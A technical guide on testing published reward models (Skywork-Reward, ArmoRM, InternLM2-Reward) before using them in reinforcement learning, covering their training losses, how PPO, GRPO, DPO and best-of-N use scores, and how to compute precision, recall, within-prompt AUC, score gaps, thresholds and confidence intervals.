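# Testing open reward models before using them to train language models

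## Reward models and how reinforcement learning uses their scores

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to rise with the quality of the response. Developers use reward models mainly in the later stages of training a language model. The language model being trained, called the policy, produces responses to many prompts, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. For some tasks, a program called a checker can score responses instead, by comparing the answer with a reference, running tests or checking a stated constraint. Many prompts have no reference answer or tests, and for those a reward model's score may be the only practical signal. Training a good reward model takes a lot of preference data, so many teams download a published one.

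Skywork, the developer of one such family, gives an example on its model card. The prompt is a word problem in which Jane has 12 apples, gives 4 away, buys 1 more and splits the rest equally among herself and her 2 siblings. It asks how many apples each person gets. One response divides 9 apples by 3 people and answers 3. The other leaves Jane out, divides 9 by 2 to get 4.5, and then answers 4. Skywork's model with 8 billion parameters (8B) gives the correct response 13.69 and the incorrect one −9.19. Its 27B model gives them 0.56 and −8.5. Both models rank the correct response higher, but their scores for it are far apart because the scores have no common unit.

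### How a reward model learns its scores

The usual training data are preference pairs. Each pair holds one prompt, a response that a person or another model judged better (the chosen response) and one judged worse (the rejected response). To turn pairs into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give its probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ on prompt $x$ as

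$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability over all pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

The loss is low when the model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. A gap of 9.06 in favor of the chosen response, which the 27B model produced in the apples example, gives a loss of about 0.0001, while the same gap in favor of the rejected response gives about 9.06. Widening the gap barely lowers the loss once the chosen response is far ahead, so training is driven mostly by pairs that the model still orders wrongly or gets right by a small margin.

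This loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score on one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 2 on one prompt need not mean the same as a score of 2 on another. A team that wants to accept or reject single responses has to find its own threshold on labelled data. The loss also doesn't account for correctness, so if the labellers preferred a tidy wrong proof to a clumsy right one, a well-trained reward model will score the wrong proof higher.

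### Best-of-N, PPO, GRPO and DPO

The simplest use is best-of-N, which samples N responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing any weights. The sample code on the model card of InternLM, another developer of reward models, draws ten responses at a temperature of 0.8 and returns the top-ranked one. Only the top-ranked response is used, so one bad response with an inflated score can spoil the result, and a larger N gives more chances for such a response to turn up. A training method called rejection sampling also fine-tunes the policy on the selected responses. According to Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, the developers of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 all used it.

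Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains on the score itself. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the reference model, a frozen copy of its starting point. A critic network estimates the expected result at each point in the response. PPO makes the sampled tokens more likely when the actual result beats the estimate and less likely when it falls short, and a clipping rule removes the incentive for large changes in one update. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a PPO run with four models of equal size (policy, critic, reference and reward model), about 200,000 prompts, about 400 iterations and a penalty coefficient of 0.01. The effect of such a coefficient depends on the size of the scores, which varies between reward models. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library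 for examining the internals of reward models, reports an average gap between the two responses of a pair of 4–10 units for Skywork's 8B model and 0.02–0.10 for ArmoRM, a model of the same size. Replacing one with the other without retuning the coefficient would shift the balance between reward and penalty about a hundredfold.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the critic. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, scores them as $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and gives response $i$ the advantage

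$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. The advantage then applies to every token of that response in a clipped update like PPO's. Suppose four responses score 4, 2, 2 and 0. The mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1.41, and the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes nothing, which removes the scale problem. The division has a cost, though. Scores of 2.02, 2.01, 2.01 and 2.00 yield the same four advantages, so if the responses are equally good and the differences are noise, the policy still receives a full-sized push towards one of them. A checker would mark all four correct, every advantage would be zero, and the prompt would have no effect on the reward part of the update. Reward models seldom produce exact ties.

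Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs and needs the reward model only as a labeller. For the online stage that *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes, the Qwen team sampled several responses from the current policy, took the ones that the reward model ranked highest ($y^+$) and lowest ($y^-$), and trained on the pair. The loss has the Bradley–Terry form, with the policy's own log-probabilities where the scores used to be:

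$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how closely the policy stays to the reference. The size of the score gap has no effect, so a pair of responses whose scores differ by 0.1 counts as much as a pair whose scores differ by 10. If all the sampled responses to a mathematics problem are wrong, the highest-scoring one still becomes the example to imitate.

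### Scalar and generative reward models

All the reward models described so far are scalar. To build one, a developer takes a chat model and replaces the final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. The prompt and response pass through the network once. A generative reward model instead writes a judgement, from which the user extracts the verdict. Skywork also publishes generative models, Skywork-Critic at 8B and 70B, which compare two responses. A person can check a written judgement for mistakes, unlike a single number, but generating text for every verdict takes more compute. A judge that only compares pairs also fits DPO more easily than PPO or GRPO, which need a number for each response.

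The relative accuracy of scalar and generative reward models has changed as new models have appeared. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, observed that generative models often ranked responses less accurately than scalar ones. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reported that their new scalar models beat the generative reward models of the time but on average trailed the best reasoning models at judging correctness. The 2024 paper also lists another type, the implicit reward of a policy trained with DPO. This reward can be computed from the log-probabilities of the policy and its starting model, but it generally ranks responses less well.

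### Skywork-Reward

The first Skywork-Reward models, released in 2024, were an 8B model built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 27B model built on Gemma-2-27B-it. Liu and colleagues trained them for two epochs on about 82,000 public preference pairs, a small number for the field. They also tried seven alternatives to the plain Bradley–Terry loss and found none better overall.

The origin of those pairs matters if the score is meant to measure correctness. About 73 per cent come from Magpie, a group of synthetic datasets whose prompts and responses were written by language models, and about half of the Magpie pairs are mathematics. Each Magpie pair consists of the highest- and lowest-scoring of five responses according to ArmoRM, another reward model, with no checker to decide which was better. The first Skywork models therefore learned much of what they learned about mathematics from ArmoRM's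 scores. Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often rated responses from an 8B Llama model above those from its 70B relatives, and they subtracted a constant by hand to correct for this. The remaining pairs were labelled by people or GPT-4. Because Skywork-Reward was trained partly on ArmoRM's scores, neither model is a fully independent check on the other.

Version 0.2 has the same design and the same two sizes, but Skywork retrained both models after removing 4,957 pairs whose prompts overlapped with a public benchmark. The training pairs are public, and the Skywork Community License allows commercial use under its conditions. Liu and colleagues did not release later versions, which they trained on more strictly filtered pairs.

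The V2 series of 2025 is a much larger project, with eight models: four on Qwen3 (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B), three on Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (1B, 3B and 8B), and an experimental second version of the Llama 8B model. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, human annotators verified a core set using search engines and other tools; for code, they had a language model execute the program. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-verified examples as a guide. The second stage was automated. One of its filters kept a pair only if the original label agreed with a reward model trained purely on human-verified data, and also with either the language-model judges or the best reward model from the first stage. The experimental version was also trained on discarded pairs with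 their labels reversed.

The paper announces the release of the models. It reports that the 40 million pairs were collected and curated, but does not announce their release. Each model's licence needs to be checked separately, because the Llama backbones are under Meta's community licences and the Qwen3 backbones are under Apache 2.0.

### ArmoRM

ArmoRM comes in one size, 8B, and computes its score differently from the others. Wang and colleagues started from a Llama-3 8B reward model that an earlier project had trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. They froze it and added a linear layer that predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, safety and code readability. The ratings came from eight public datasets, some rated by people and some by GPT-4, and were all rescaled from 0 to 1.

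A second small network, the gating network, combines the ratings. It takes the model's internal representation of the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that add up to one, so safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and little for a mathematics problem. Wang and colleagues trained this network with the Bradley–Terry loss on ten preference datasets. Because most of the ratings rose with length, they also subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each rating, chosen so that the corrected rating had zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. The final score is the weighted sum of the corrected ratings. Weighted averages of numbers between 0 and 1 are close together, which probably explains ArmoRM's tiny score gaps.

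The correction holds on average over one dataset, so a longer response to a particular prompt can still gain from its length. Annotators rated correctness on a scale, and their ratings cover general assistance rather than verified answers. Wang and colleagues released ArmoRM's code and weights, and the source datasets are open. The model card lists the weights under the Llama 3 licence.

### InternLM2-Reward

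InternLM2-Reward comes in three sizes, with 1.8B, 7B and 20B parameters. The InternLM team started each model from a fine-tuned InternLM2 chat model and trained it on 2.4 million preference pairs in English and Chinese, partly labelled by people and partly synthetic. To make easy pairs count for less, they multiplied the usual ranking loss by $(1 - 2\max(0, P - \tfrac{1}{2}))^2$, where $P$ is the predicted probability that the chosen response wins. A pair at $P = 0.6$ keeps 64 per cent of its loss, a pair at $P = 0.9$ keeps 4 per cent, and a pair that the model ranks in the wrong order keeps all of it. A second term pushes scores into the range −5 to 5, so the team didn't have to retune PPO whenever they retrained the reward model.

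During PPO, InternLM's developers gave the reward model each response with a system prompt matched to its domain, because the model had learned different kinds of preference under different system prompts. The sample code on InternLM's model card uses no system prompt, and the benchmark results printed there were also obtained without one. Anyone who follows the card therefore runs the model under different conditions than its developers did in training.

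The model card describes the 2.4 million training pairs only by topic and links to no dataset, so outsiders cannot search them for test items. The training recipe is available, and the open toolkit XTuner offers the same loss, as documented on its page *Reward Model 介绍*. The code is under the Apache 2.0 licence. The weights are open for academic research, and commercial users can apply for a free licence.

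### Newer models

ArmoRM and InternLM2-Reward both date from 2024, and a team choosing today should treat them as baselines. Skywork-Reward-V2 is the most direct successor to the scalar models here. InternLM lists a newer collection called POLAR. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a method of the same name, which pretrains a model to tell policies apart before using it as a reward model. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, also from 2025, covers images and video. Malik and colleagues released reward models based on Llama 3.1, at 8B and 70B. The older models still appear in research. *reward-lens* (April 2026) uses Skywork-Reward v0.2 and ArmoRM as its test subjects, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) cites both Skywork generations.

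### Why a published score does not settle the choice

Model cards usually quote a result on RewardBench, a benchmark that counts how often a reward model scores the better of two fixed responses higher. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and seven newer benchmarks. Once a model had passed about 80 per cent on RewardBench, further gains there came with better, worse or unchanged results on the other benchmarks. The top of the ranking is also less varied than it looks, since 16 of the best 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data. The Skywork team had already run into the problem in 2024, when the versions it held back scored three points higher than the first release, and Liu and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether the gain came from overfitting or a better training signal.

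Even a reliable benchmark result does not account for the policy being trained. Malik and colleagues found that the best reward model for reinforcement learning depends on the training set-up, and that results can degrade considerably when the reward model and the policy are built from different base models. A team training a Qwen policy can therefore get poor results from a top-ranked Llama-based reward model.

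The responses change during training as well. The InternLM team saw its policy move towards responses that the reward model overrated. After each of three rounds, the team added preference pairs to correct the patterns it had found, and 20 to 100 pairs were enough to suppress one pattern. A benchmark of responses written beforehand by other models is unlikely to contain these cases. To find them, a team has to sample responses from the policy it plans to train (on-policy responses), score them, and repeat this as the policy changes.

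## Computing precision, recall and separation from labelled responses

To test a reward model for a particular training run, a team needs, in each domain, prompts like the ones it will train on, several responses to each prompt from its own policy, a correct-or-incorrect label for every response, and the reward model's score for every response. Precision, recall, pairwise accuracy and AUC can all be computed from these data. The same reward model can do well on one of these metrics and poorly on another, mainly because some compare scores across prompts and others compare them only within a prompt.

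### Collecting, labelling and scoring the responses

Frick, Li and colleagues' *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) describes a public dataset, PPE, built with a procedure that a team can copy. They took up to 500 prompts from each of five benchmarks with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, code and instruction following. Four language models each produced 32 responses per prompt, and the benchmarks' checkers labelled them. Frick and colleagues avoided planted errors because those differ from the mistakes a policy makes by itself. Responses sampled from one model can also be very similar, which makes the test harder.

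A team preparing a training run would replace the four models with its own policy and run it with the temperature, system prompt and length limit planned for training. The prompts should also match the training set. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that measured accuracy can mislead when the prompts or responses differ substantially from those in training.

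A checker can label most mathematics, code and instruction-following responses, though some hand-checking is worthwhile. For the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used programs to test whether each response met a constraint such as avoiding a certain letter. They then checked by hand that meeting the constraint hadn't made the response worse in other ways. For mathematics, they took a majority vote and then verified every item themselves, because programs that extract final answers are brittle.

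Mistakes such as a wrong chat template or a missing system prompt can distort a reward model's scores. A team can catch many of them by reproducing a published benchmark result first. In *Poolwise*, a study of reward models as filters for training data, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) made twelve such comparisons across seven models and came within 1.0 point each time. However, ArmoRM's combined score on RewardBench 2 was 4.8 points below the published figure. When they rescored three models on another type of GPU at higher numerical precision, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or better.

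Ranking accuracy is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in the right order, so it can't be computed for prompts whose responses are all correct or all incorrect. Frick and colleagues dropped these prompts. They also dropped most prompts with less than 10 per cent or more than 90 per cent correct responses, to remove lucky guesses and very easy prompts. If each response is independently correct with probability $p$, all $m$ responses to a prompt get the same label with probability $p^m + (1-p)^m$. At $p = 0.1$, this happens for about 43 per cent of prompts with 8 responses each and 3 per cent of prompts with 32.

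The dropped prompts should still stay in the file. Prompts with eight wrong responses help measure how often a threshold accepts wrong answers, and removing the hardest prompts makes the policy look more accurate than it is.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

Suppose the team accepts every response that scores above a threshold $t$. Each response then falls into one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix:

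| | Labelled correct | Labelled incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Score above $t$ (accepted) | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Score at or below $t$ (rejected) | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The main rates are ratios of these counts:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

Recall uses only the correct responses and the false-positive rate only the incorrect ones, so neither changes just because the mix of the two changes. Precision uses both. With base rate $\pi$, recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$, Bayes' rule gives

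$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) F}$$

Suppose a reward model with recall 0.8 and false-positive rate 0.2 judges 1,000 responses. If 500 are correct, it accepts 400 correct and 100 incorrect responses, for a precision of 0.80. If only 100 are correct, it accepts 80 correct and 180 incorrect responses, and precision falls to 0.31, although the model's recall and false-positive rate haven't changed. To reach a precision of 0.80 in the second case with the same recall, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.022.

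Benchmarks often have balanced labels, which hides this effect. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on rewarding agents that operate computers through the screen, tested judges on 700 successful and 709 failed attempts. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash with a method called ZeroGUI, had a precision of 89.8 per cent and a recall of 63.0 per cent, which imply a false-positive rate of about 7 per cent. If only a tenth of the attempts had succeeded, the same recall and false-positive rate would have given a precision of about 50 per cent.

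A team should measure recall and the false-positive rate, then compute precision for the base rate it expects in training. Precision will rise as the policy improves, even if the reward model gets no better at judging. Recall and the false-positive rate can also change with difficulty, since wrong answers to hard problems may look more convincing than wrong answers to easy ones. The team should therefore measure both on prompts as difficult as those it will use in training.

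Raising the threshold lowers both recall and the false-positive rate. Li and colleagues show that precision rises if the false-positive rate falls by a larger proportion than recall does. For example, if recall falls from 0.8 to 0.7, precision rises if the false-positive rate falls from 0.2 to below 0.175. In their derivation, the strength of the training signal depends on J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate.

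### Pairwise accuracy and AUC

Pairwise accuracy and AUC need no threshold. For a prompt with $n^+$ correct responses and $n^-$ incorrect ones, compare every correct response $c$ with every incorrect response $w$:

$$A = \frac{1}{n^+ n^-} \sum_{c}\sum_{w} \Big( \mathbf{1}[r(c) > r(w)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[r(c) = r(w)] \Big)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. $A$ is the prompt's pairwise accuracy over all correct–incorrect pairs, or AUC. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. Averaging $A$ over prompts gives each prompt equal weight, while counting all the pairs together gives more weight to prompts with an even mix of labels. Some benchmarks count differently. In most of RewardBench 2, a reward model succeeds only if it scores the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing succeeds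 25 per cent of the time instead of 50.

Ties count as half because the user would have to break them at random. Scalar reward models seldom give two responses the same score, but judges that write a number often do. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate responses from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and about two-thirds of the pairs in the main comparison were tied. Leaving out ties would have raised its agreement with the reference labels from 55.2 per cent, with ties counted as half, to 67.6 per cent.

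Applying the same formula to all responses at once, regardless of prompt, gives the pooled AUC. This measures something quite different, because most of the pairs compare responses to different prompts. If all $P$ prompts have the same number of correct responses and the same number of incorrect ones, only one pair in $P$ compares responses to the same prompt. In a test with 200 prompts, 99.5 per cent of the pairs compare responses to different prompts.

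Pooling responses across prompts can give a high AUC to a reward model that cannot rank responses to the same prompt. Suppose nine of ten responses to an easy prompt are correct and one of ten responses to a hard prompt is. A reward model that scores every response to the easy prompt 2 and every response to the hard prompt −2 has an AUC of 0.5 on each prompt, no better than chance, but a pooled AUC of 0.90. Landesberg found a milder version of this in real data from 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 within prompts, and 74 per cent of the variance in its scores was between prompts.

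Frick and colleagues rescale the scores for each prompt so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, then pool them to compute the AUC. This removes differences in level between prompts, so their AUC is much closer to a within-prompt measure and isn't comparable with one computed from raw scores.

### Why one threshold may not fit all prompts

Pooling can also make a perfect ranker look mediocre. The cause is that the Bradley–Terry loss, as noted earlier, stays the same when any constant $c(x)$ is added to every score for a prompt $x$:

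$$\sigma\big([r(x,y^+) + c(x)] - [r(x,y^-) + c(x)]\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

*ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strongly people prefer one response to another, makes the same point about whole domains. If the training pairs never compare a poem with a piece of code, there is no basis for comparing their scores. For the same reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading a single score as the probability that a response is correct.

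Four responses to each of two prompts are enough to show the problem:

| | Correct responses | Incorrect responses | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 5, 4 | 3, 2 | 3.5 |
| Prompt B | 1, 0 | −1, −2 | −0.5 |

Within each prompt, both correct responses score higher than both incorrect ones, so the AUC is 1 for both A and B. Pooling the two prompts gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. The correct responses to A score higher in all eight of their pairs. The correct responses to B score higher than the two incorrect ones to B but lower than the two incorrect ones to A, so they score higher in four of their eight pairs. The pooled AUC is 12/16, or 0.75.

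A threshold of 0.5 accepts all four responses to A and one response to B. Three of those five are correct, so precision is 0.60. There are four correct responses in total, so recall is 0.75. No single threshold separates the correct responses from the incorrect ones. A threshold of 3.5 gives perfect precision but a recall of 0.50, and a threshold of −0.5 gives perfect recall but a precision of 0.67. If the team instead accepts responses that score above their prompt's mean, it accepts those scoring 5 and 4 for A and 1 and 0 for B, and precision and recall are both 1.

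Real reward models' scores do shift between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the share of score variation that lay between prompts on the validation part of HelpSteer2, a public set of rated responses. The share was between 0.34 and 0.64 for six reward models of 7B to 8B, including a Skywork model from each generation and ArmoRM, and about zero for the human ratings of the same responses. ArmoRM's training constrains the level of its scores more than the Skywork models' training does, because the loss used to fit its individual ratings penalises a shift. But its gating network was trained on pairs, so the combined score has no guaranteed level either.

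Subtracting the mean does not always help. It worked well in the example because half the responses to each prompt were correct. If we add a prompt C with four incorrect responses scored −3, −4, −5 and −6, the threshold of 0.5 rejects all four. The mean of C is −4.5, so the rule that subtracts the mean accepts two of them, and its precision drops from 1 to 0.67. Subtracting the mean discarded the useful information that all the responses to C had low scores.

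Subtracting a prompt's mean score can make selection worse in practice. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled the responses to many prompts, kept the top-scoring 30 per cent and measured their quality. They then repeated the selection with centred scores, subtracting from each score the reward model's mean score on separately sampled responses to the same prompt. On the original HelpSteer data, the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. On IFEval, a set of prompts with checkable constraints, the share of selected responses that met every constraint fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. The level of the scores on a prompt has no guaranteed meaning, but for these models it was related to the quality of the responses. A team that wants a threshold should try both raw and centred scores on its own labelled data.

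### Which measure matters for which use

For GRPO, the relevant figure is the AUC within each prompt, averaged over prompts. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each score, so the per-prompt constant disappears. In the worked example the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 for both prompts, and the pooled AUC of 0.75 does not affect training. In theory, the constant is also harmless in other reinforcement learning on raw scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) puts reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt into one equivalence class. As *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) restates the result, all members of a class have the same optimal policy when training maximises the score minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

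Some evidence suggests that AUC predicts training results. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to choose DPO training pairs for the same Llama 8B model and had people compare the resulting policies. Of their correctness measures, AUC had the higher correlation with human preference across all five benchmarks. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the study covered only nine reward models and one base model and included no PPO or GRPO runs.

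Best-of-N also works within a prompt, but only the response at the top counts, so AUC can be a poor guide. Take ten responses, five of them correct. If one incorrect response scores highest and the rest are in perfect order, the AUC is 0.8 and best-of-10 returns a wrong answer. If one correct response scores lowest and the rest are in perfect order, the AUC is again 0.8 and best-of-10 returns a right one. The better measure is how often the top-scoring response is correct. With $M$ labelled responses to a prompt, sorted from highest to lowest score, and $z_k = 1$ if the response in place $k$ is correct and 0 otherwise, the expected accuracy of best-of-N is

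$$\sum_{k=1}^{M-N+1} z_k \, \frac{\binom{M-k}{N-1}}{\binom{M}{N}}$$

The fraction is the chance that response $k$ scores highest among $N$ responses drawn at random from the $M$. An incorrect response ranked first out of ten is selected in 20 per cent of draws at $N=2$ and in all of them at $N=10$, so a team should compute the formula for the $N$ it plans to use. PPE computes it for every $N$ up to 32.

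Landesberg also reports the share of the possible gain that the judge achieved, which is its improvement over a random choice divided by a perfect selector's improvement. GPT-5's ratings achieved 21 per cent. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 directly which of two responses was better raised the share from 21 to 61 per cent, so ties accounted for much of the loss there. Even a perfect ranker will choose a bad response if every response is bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, found that best-of-N chose more than twice as many unacceptable responses when N was 32 as when it was 1.

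The pooled figures matter when the reward is binary, with 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. The team then needs the precision, recall and false-positive rate at the exact threshold it will use, on all prompts, including those with only one kind of label. Thresholding can also discard a good ranking: if GRPO used the threshold of 0.5 in the worked example, all four responses to prompt A would get a reward of 1. Every advantage would then be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from that prompt, even though the reward model had ranked its responses perfectly. On prompt B, the correct response with a reward of 0 would get an advantage of −0.58, the same as the two incorrect ones.

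A reward model that accurately ranks responses to the same prompt may still select poorly across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained two versions of a 1.7B reward model that differed only in whether the loss included a term for matching each prompt's average human rating. The version without the term had slightly higher pairwise accuracy within prompts (0.761 against 0.753), but the responses it selected from the whole pool were rated 0.118 points lower.

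### The size of the score gap

AUC records only which response scored higher. GRPO and PPO also respond to how much higher, so a team should measure the gap between the average correct and average incorrect score on each prompt, in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{\bar r_{\text{correct}} - \bar r_{\text{incorrect}}}{s}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of all the scores for that prompt. This is the same division that GRPO makes, so $d$ is the difference between the average advantage of correct and incorrect responses. For prompt A it is (4.5 − 2.5)/1.118, or 1.79. A perfect checker would give 2, since it would score the two correct responses equally and wouldn't spend part of the variation on ranking one above the other.

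The largest possible $d$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of correct responses. This is 2 when half are correct and 3.33 when a tenth are. Multiplying $d$ by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ removes the dependence on $p$ and gives the correlation between score and label, which is 0.89 for prompt A. This correlation can be averaged over prompts.

The standard deviation $s$ is also worth recording because a tiny $s$ amplifies noise under GRPO, as described earlier, but gives a weak signal under PPO. Razin and colleagues use the term reward variance for $s^2$ computed over the policy's likely responses, and they prove that a low value makes training slow however accurate the ranking is. Multiplying all scores by 10 multiplies this variance by 100, so comparing the variances of Skywork and ArmoRM is meaningless until the team has put their scores on a common scale.

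Large gaps should also be more reliable than small ones. A team can check this by grouping pairs by the size of the gap and computing the accuracy in each group. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained on records of users' conversations, with scores that come from predicted probabilities. Pairs with a gap of at least 0.2 made up about half the total, and the model ordered 87 per cent of them correctly. Accuracy kept rising with the size of the gap. If a reward model's accuracy doesn't rise in this way, the model causes its largest updates on pairs that it orders no more accurately than usual.

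The Ties questions in RewardBench 2 test a related property. Each has several equally good answers, as when the question asks for a color of the rainbow. Part of the score depends on whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored correct ones. If a reward model fails this test, training with it gives the policy a stronger incentive to prefer one correct answer over another than to prefer correct answers over wrong ones.

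### Choosing a threshold

The team should choose the threshold on one set of prompts and report results on another, because the threshold that performs best on one sample does so partly by chance. All responses to the same prompt must go in the same set. They share that prompt's constant, so dividing them between the sets would fit the threshold to constants that also appear in the test.

The team computes recall and the false-positive rate on the first set, using each distinct score as a threshold. It then chooses a threshold by a rule fixed in advance, such as the highest recall with a false-positive rate below 5 per cent, and applies it unchanged to the second set. Repeating the procedure with the sets swapped uses all the data and shows how much the threshold changes.

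A reward model's threshold keeps a similar share of responses on similar prompts, but may keep a much larger share on a new dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set each model's threshold to keep 30 per cent of the responses on one half of the HelpSteer validation prompts. The same thresholds kept between 26 and 35 per cent on the other half, but 46 to 60 per cent on HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. A threshold taken from a model card or a public benchmark could therefore accept twice as many responses as the team expects. The team should set a separate threshold for each domain and check it again during training, because the policy's responses change.

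Some teams may prefer a probability to a yes-or-no decision. The usual method fits two numbers $a$ and $b$ on labelled responses so that $\sigma(a\,r + b)$ matches the observed share of correct responses. The labelled set must have the base rate that the team expects in training. If the team fits the formula on a balanced set and then uses it where a tenth of the responses are correct, a response with a stated probability of 0.80 has a 0.31 probability of being correct, the same drop as in the precision example.

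Rho and Lee instead propose training the reward model on data in which labellers could reject every response to a prompt. The loss fixes the score of this rejection option at zero, so a positive score means "acceptable" on any prompt. In their experiments, filtering by this score produced 70 per cent fewer unacceptable responses than best-of-N. The method requires new preference data and a new training run, so it does not help a team that wants to use a published model as it is.

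### Confidence intervals and the number of samples

Eight responses to one prompt are not eight independent pieces of evidence, because a reward model that misjudges one of them is likely to misjudge others. An interval that ignores this will be too narrow. The standard remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts:

1. Draw as many prompts as the test contains, at random and with replacement.
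2. Take all the responses to each drawn prompt, and compute the measure.
3. Repeat 1,000 times or more, and report the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the results.

Landesberg computes intervals this way, with 1,000 repetitions. To compare two reward models, the team should use the same drawn prompts for both and compute the interval for the difference between their results. Many prompts are hard for both models, so the difference is usually much less noisy than either result alone.

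A standard formula from survey sampling helps with planning. If each prompt contributes $m$ responses whose outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ responses are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 200 prompts, 8 responses each and $\rho = 0.5$, the 1,600 responses are worth about 356. More responses per prompt would never bring this above 400, whereas doubling the number of prompts doubles it. The correlation between accept-or-reject decisions will differ somewhat from the correlation between scores, but the shares of 0.34 to 0.64 that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured suggest that 0.5 is a reasonable guess.

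The 95 per cent interval for a rate $q$ extends about $1.96\sqrt{q(1-q)/n_{\text{eff}}}$ to each side. Measuring a false-positive rate near 0.2 to within 0.05 takes about 246 independent incorrect responses. Measuring recall near 0.8 to the same precision takes as many correct responses. If only a tenth of the policy's responses are correct, the team has to sample about 2,460 to get them, and more if the responses are correlated. Very low false-positive rates need a separate calculation. If the reward model accepts none of $n$ independent incorrect responses, the upper 95 per cent limit on the rate is about $3/n$. To show that the rate is below the 0.022 from the earlier example, the team therefore needs at least 136 independent incorrect responses, all of them rejected by the reward model.

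The sample size for the average AUC within prompts is the number of prompts with both labels. If the AUC varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.25, 96 prompts give a confidence interval of about ±0.05. Distinguishing two reward models that differ by 0.02 would take many more prompts.

### How wrong labels distort the result

Labels contain mistakes too, and checkers' error rates vary by domain. Suppose a fraction $a$ of the responses labelled correct are really incorrect, a fraction $b$ of those labelled incorrect are really correct, and the mistakes have nothing to do with the scores. Then the measured AUC is

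$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1 - a - b)(\text{AUC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

so random mistakes pull the result towards chance. How far depends on the base rate. Take a checker that mislabels 5 per cent of all responses at random and a reward model with a true AUC of 0.90. When half the responses are correct, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.05 and the measured AUC is 0.86. When a tenth are correct, the few true successes mix with 5 per cent of a large number of failures. Almost a third of the responses labelled correct are then wrong, and the measured AUC drops to 0.77.

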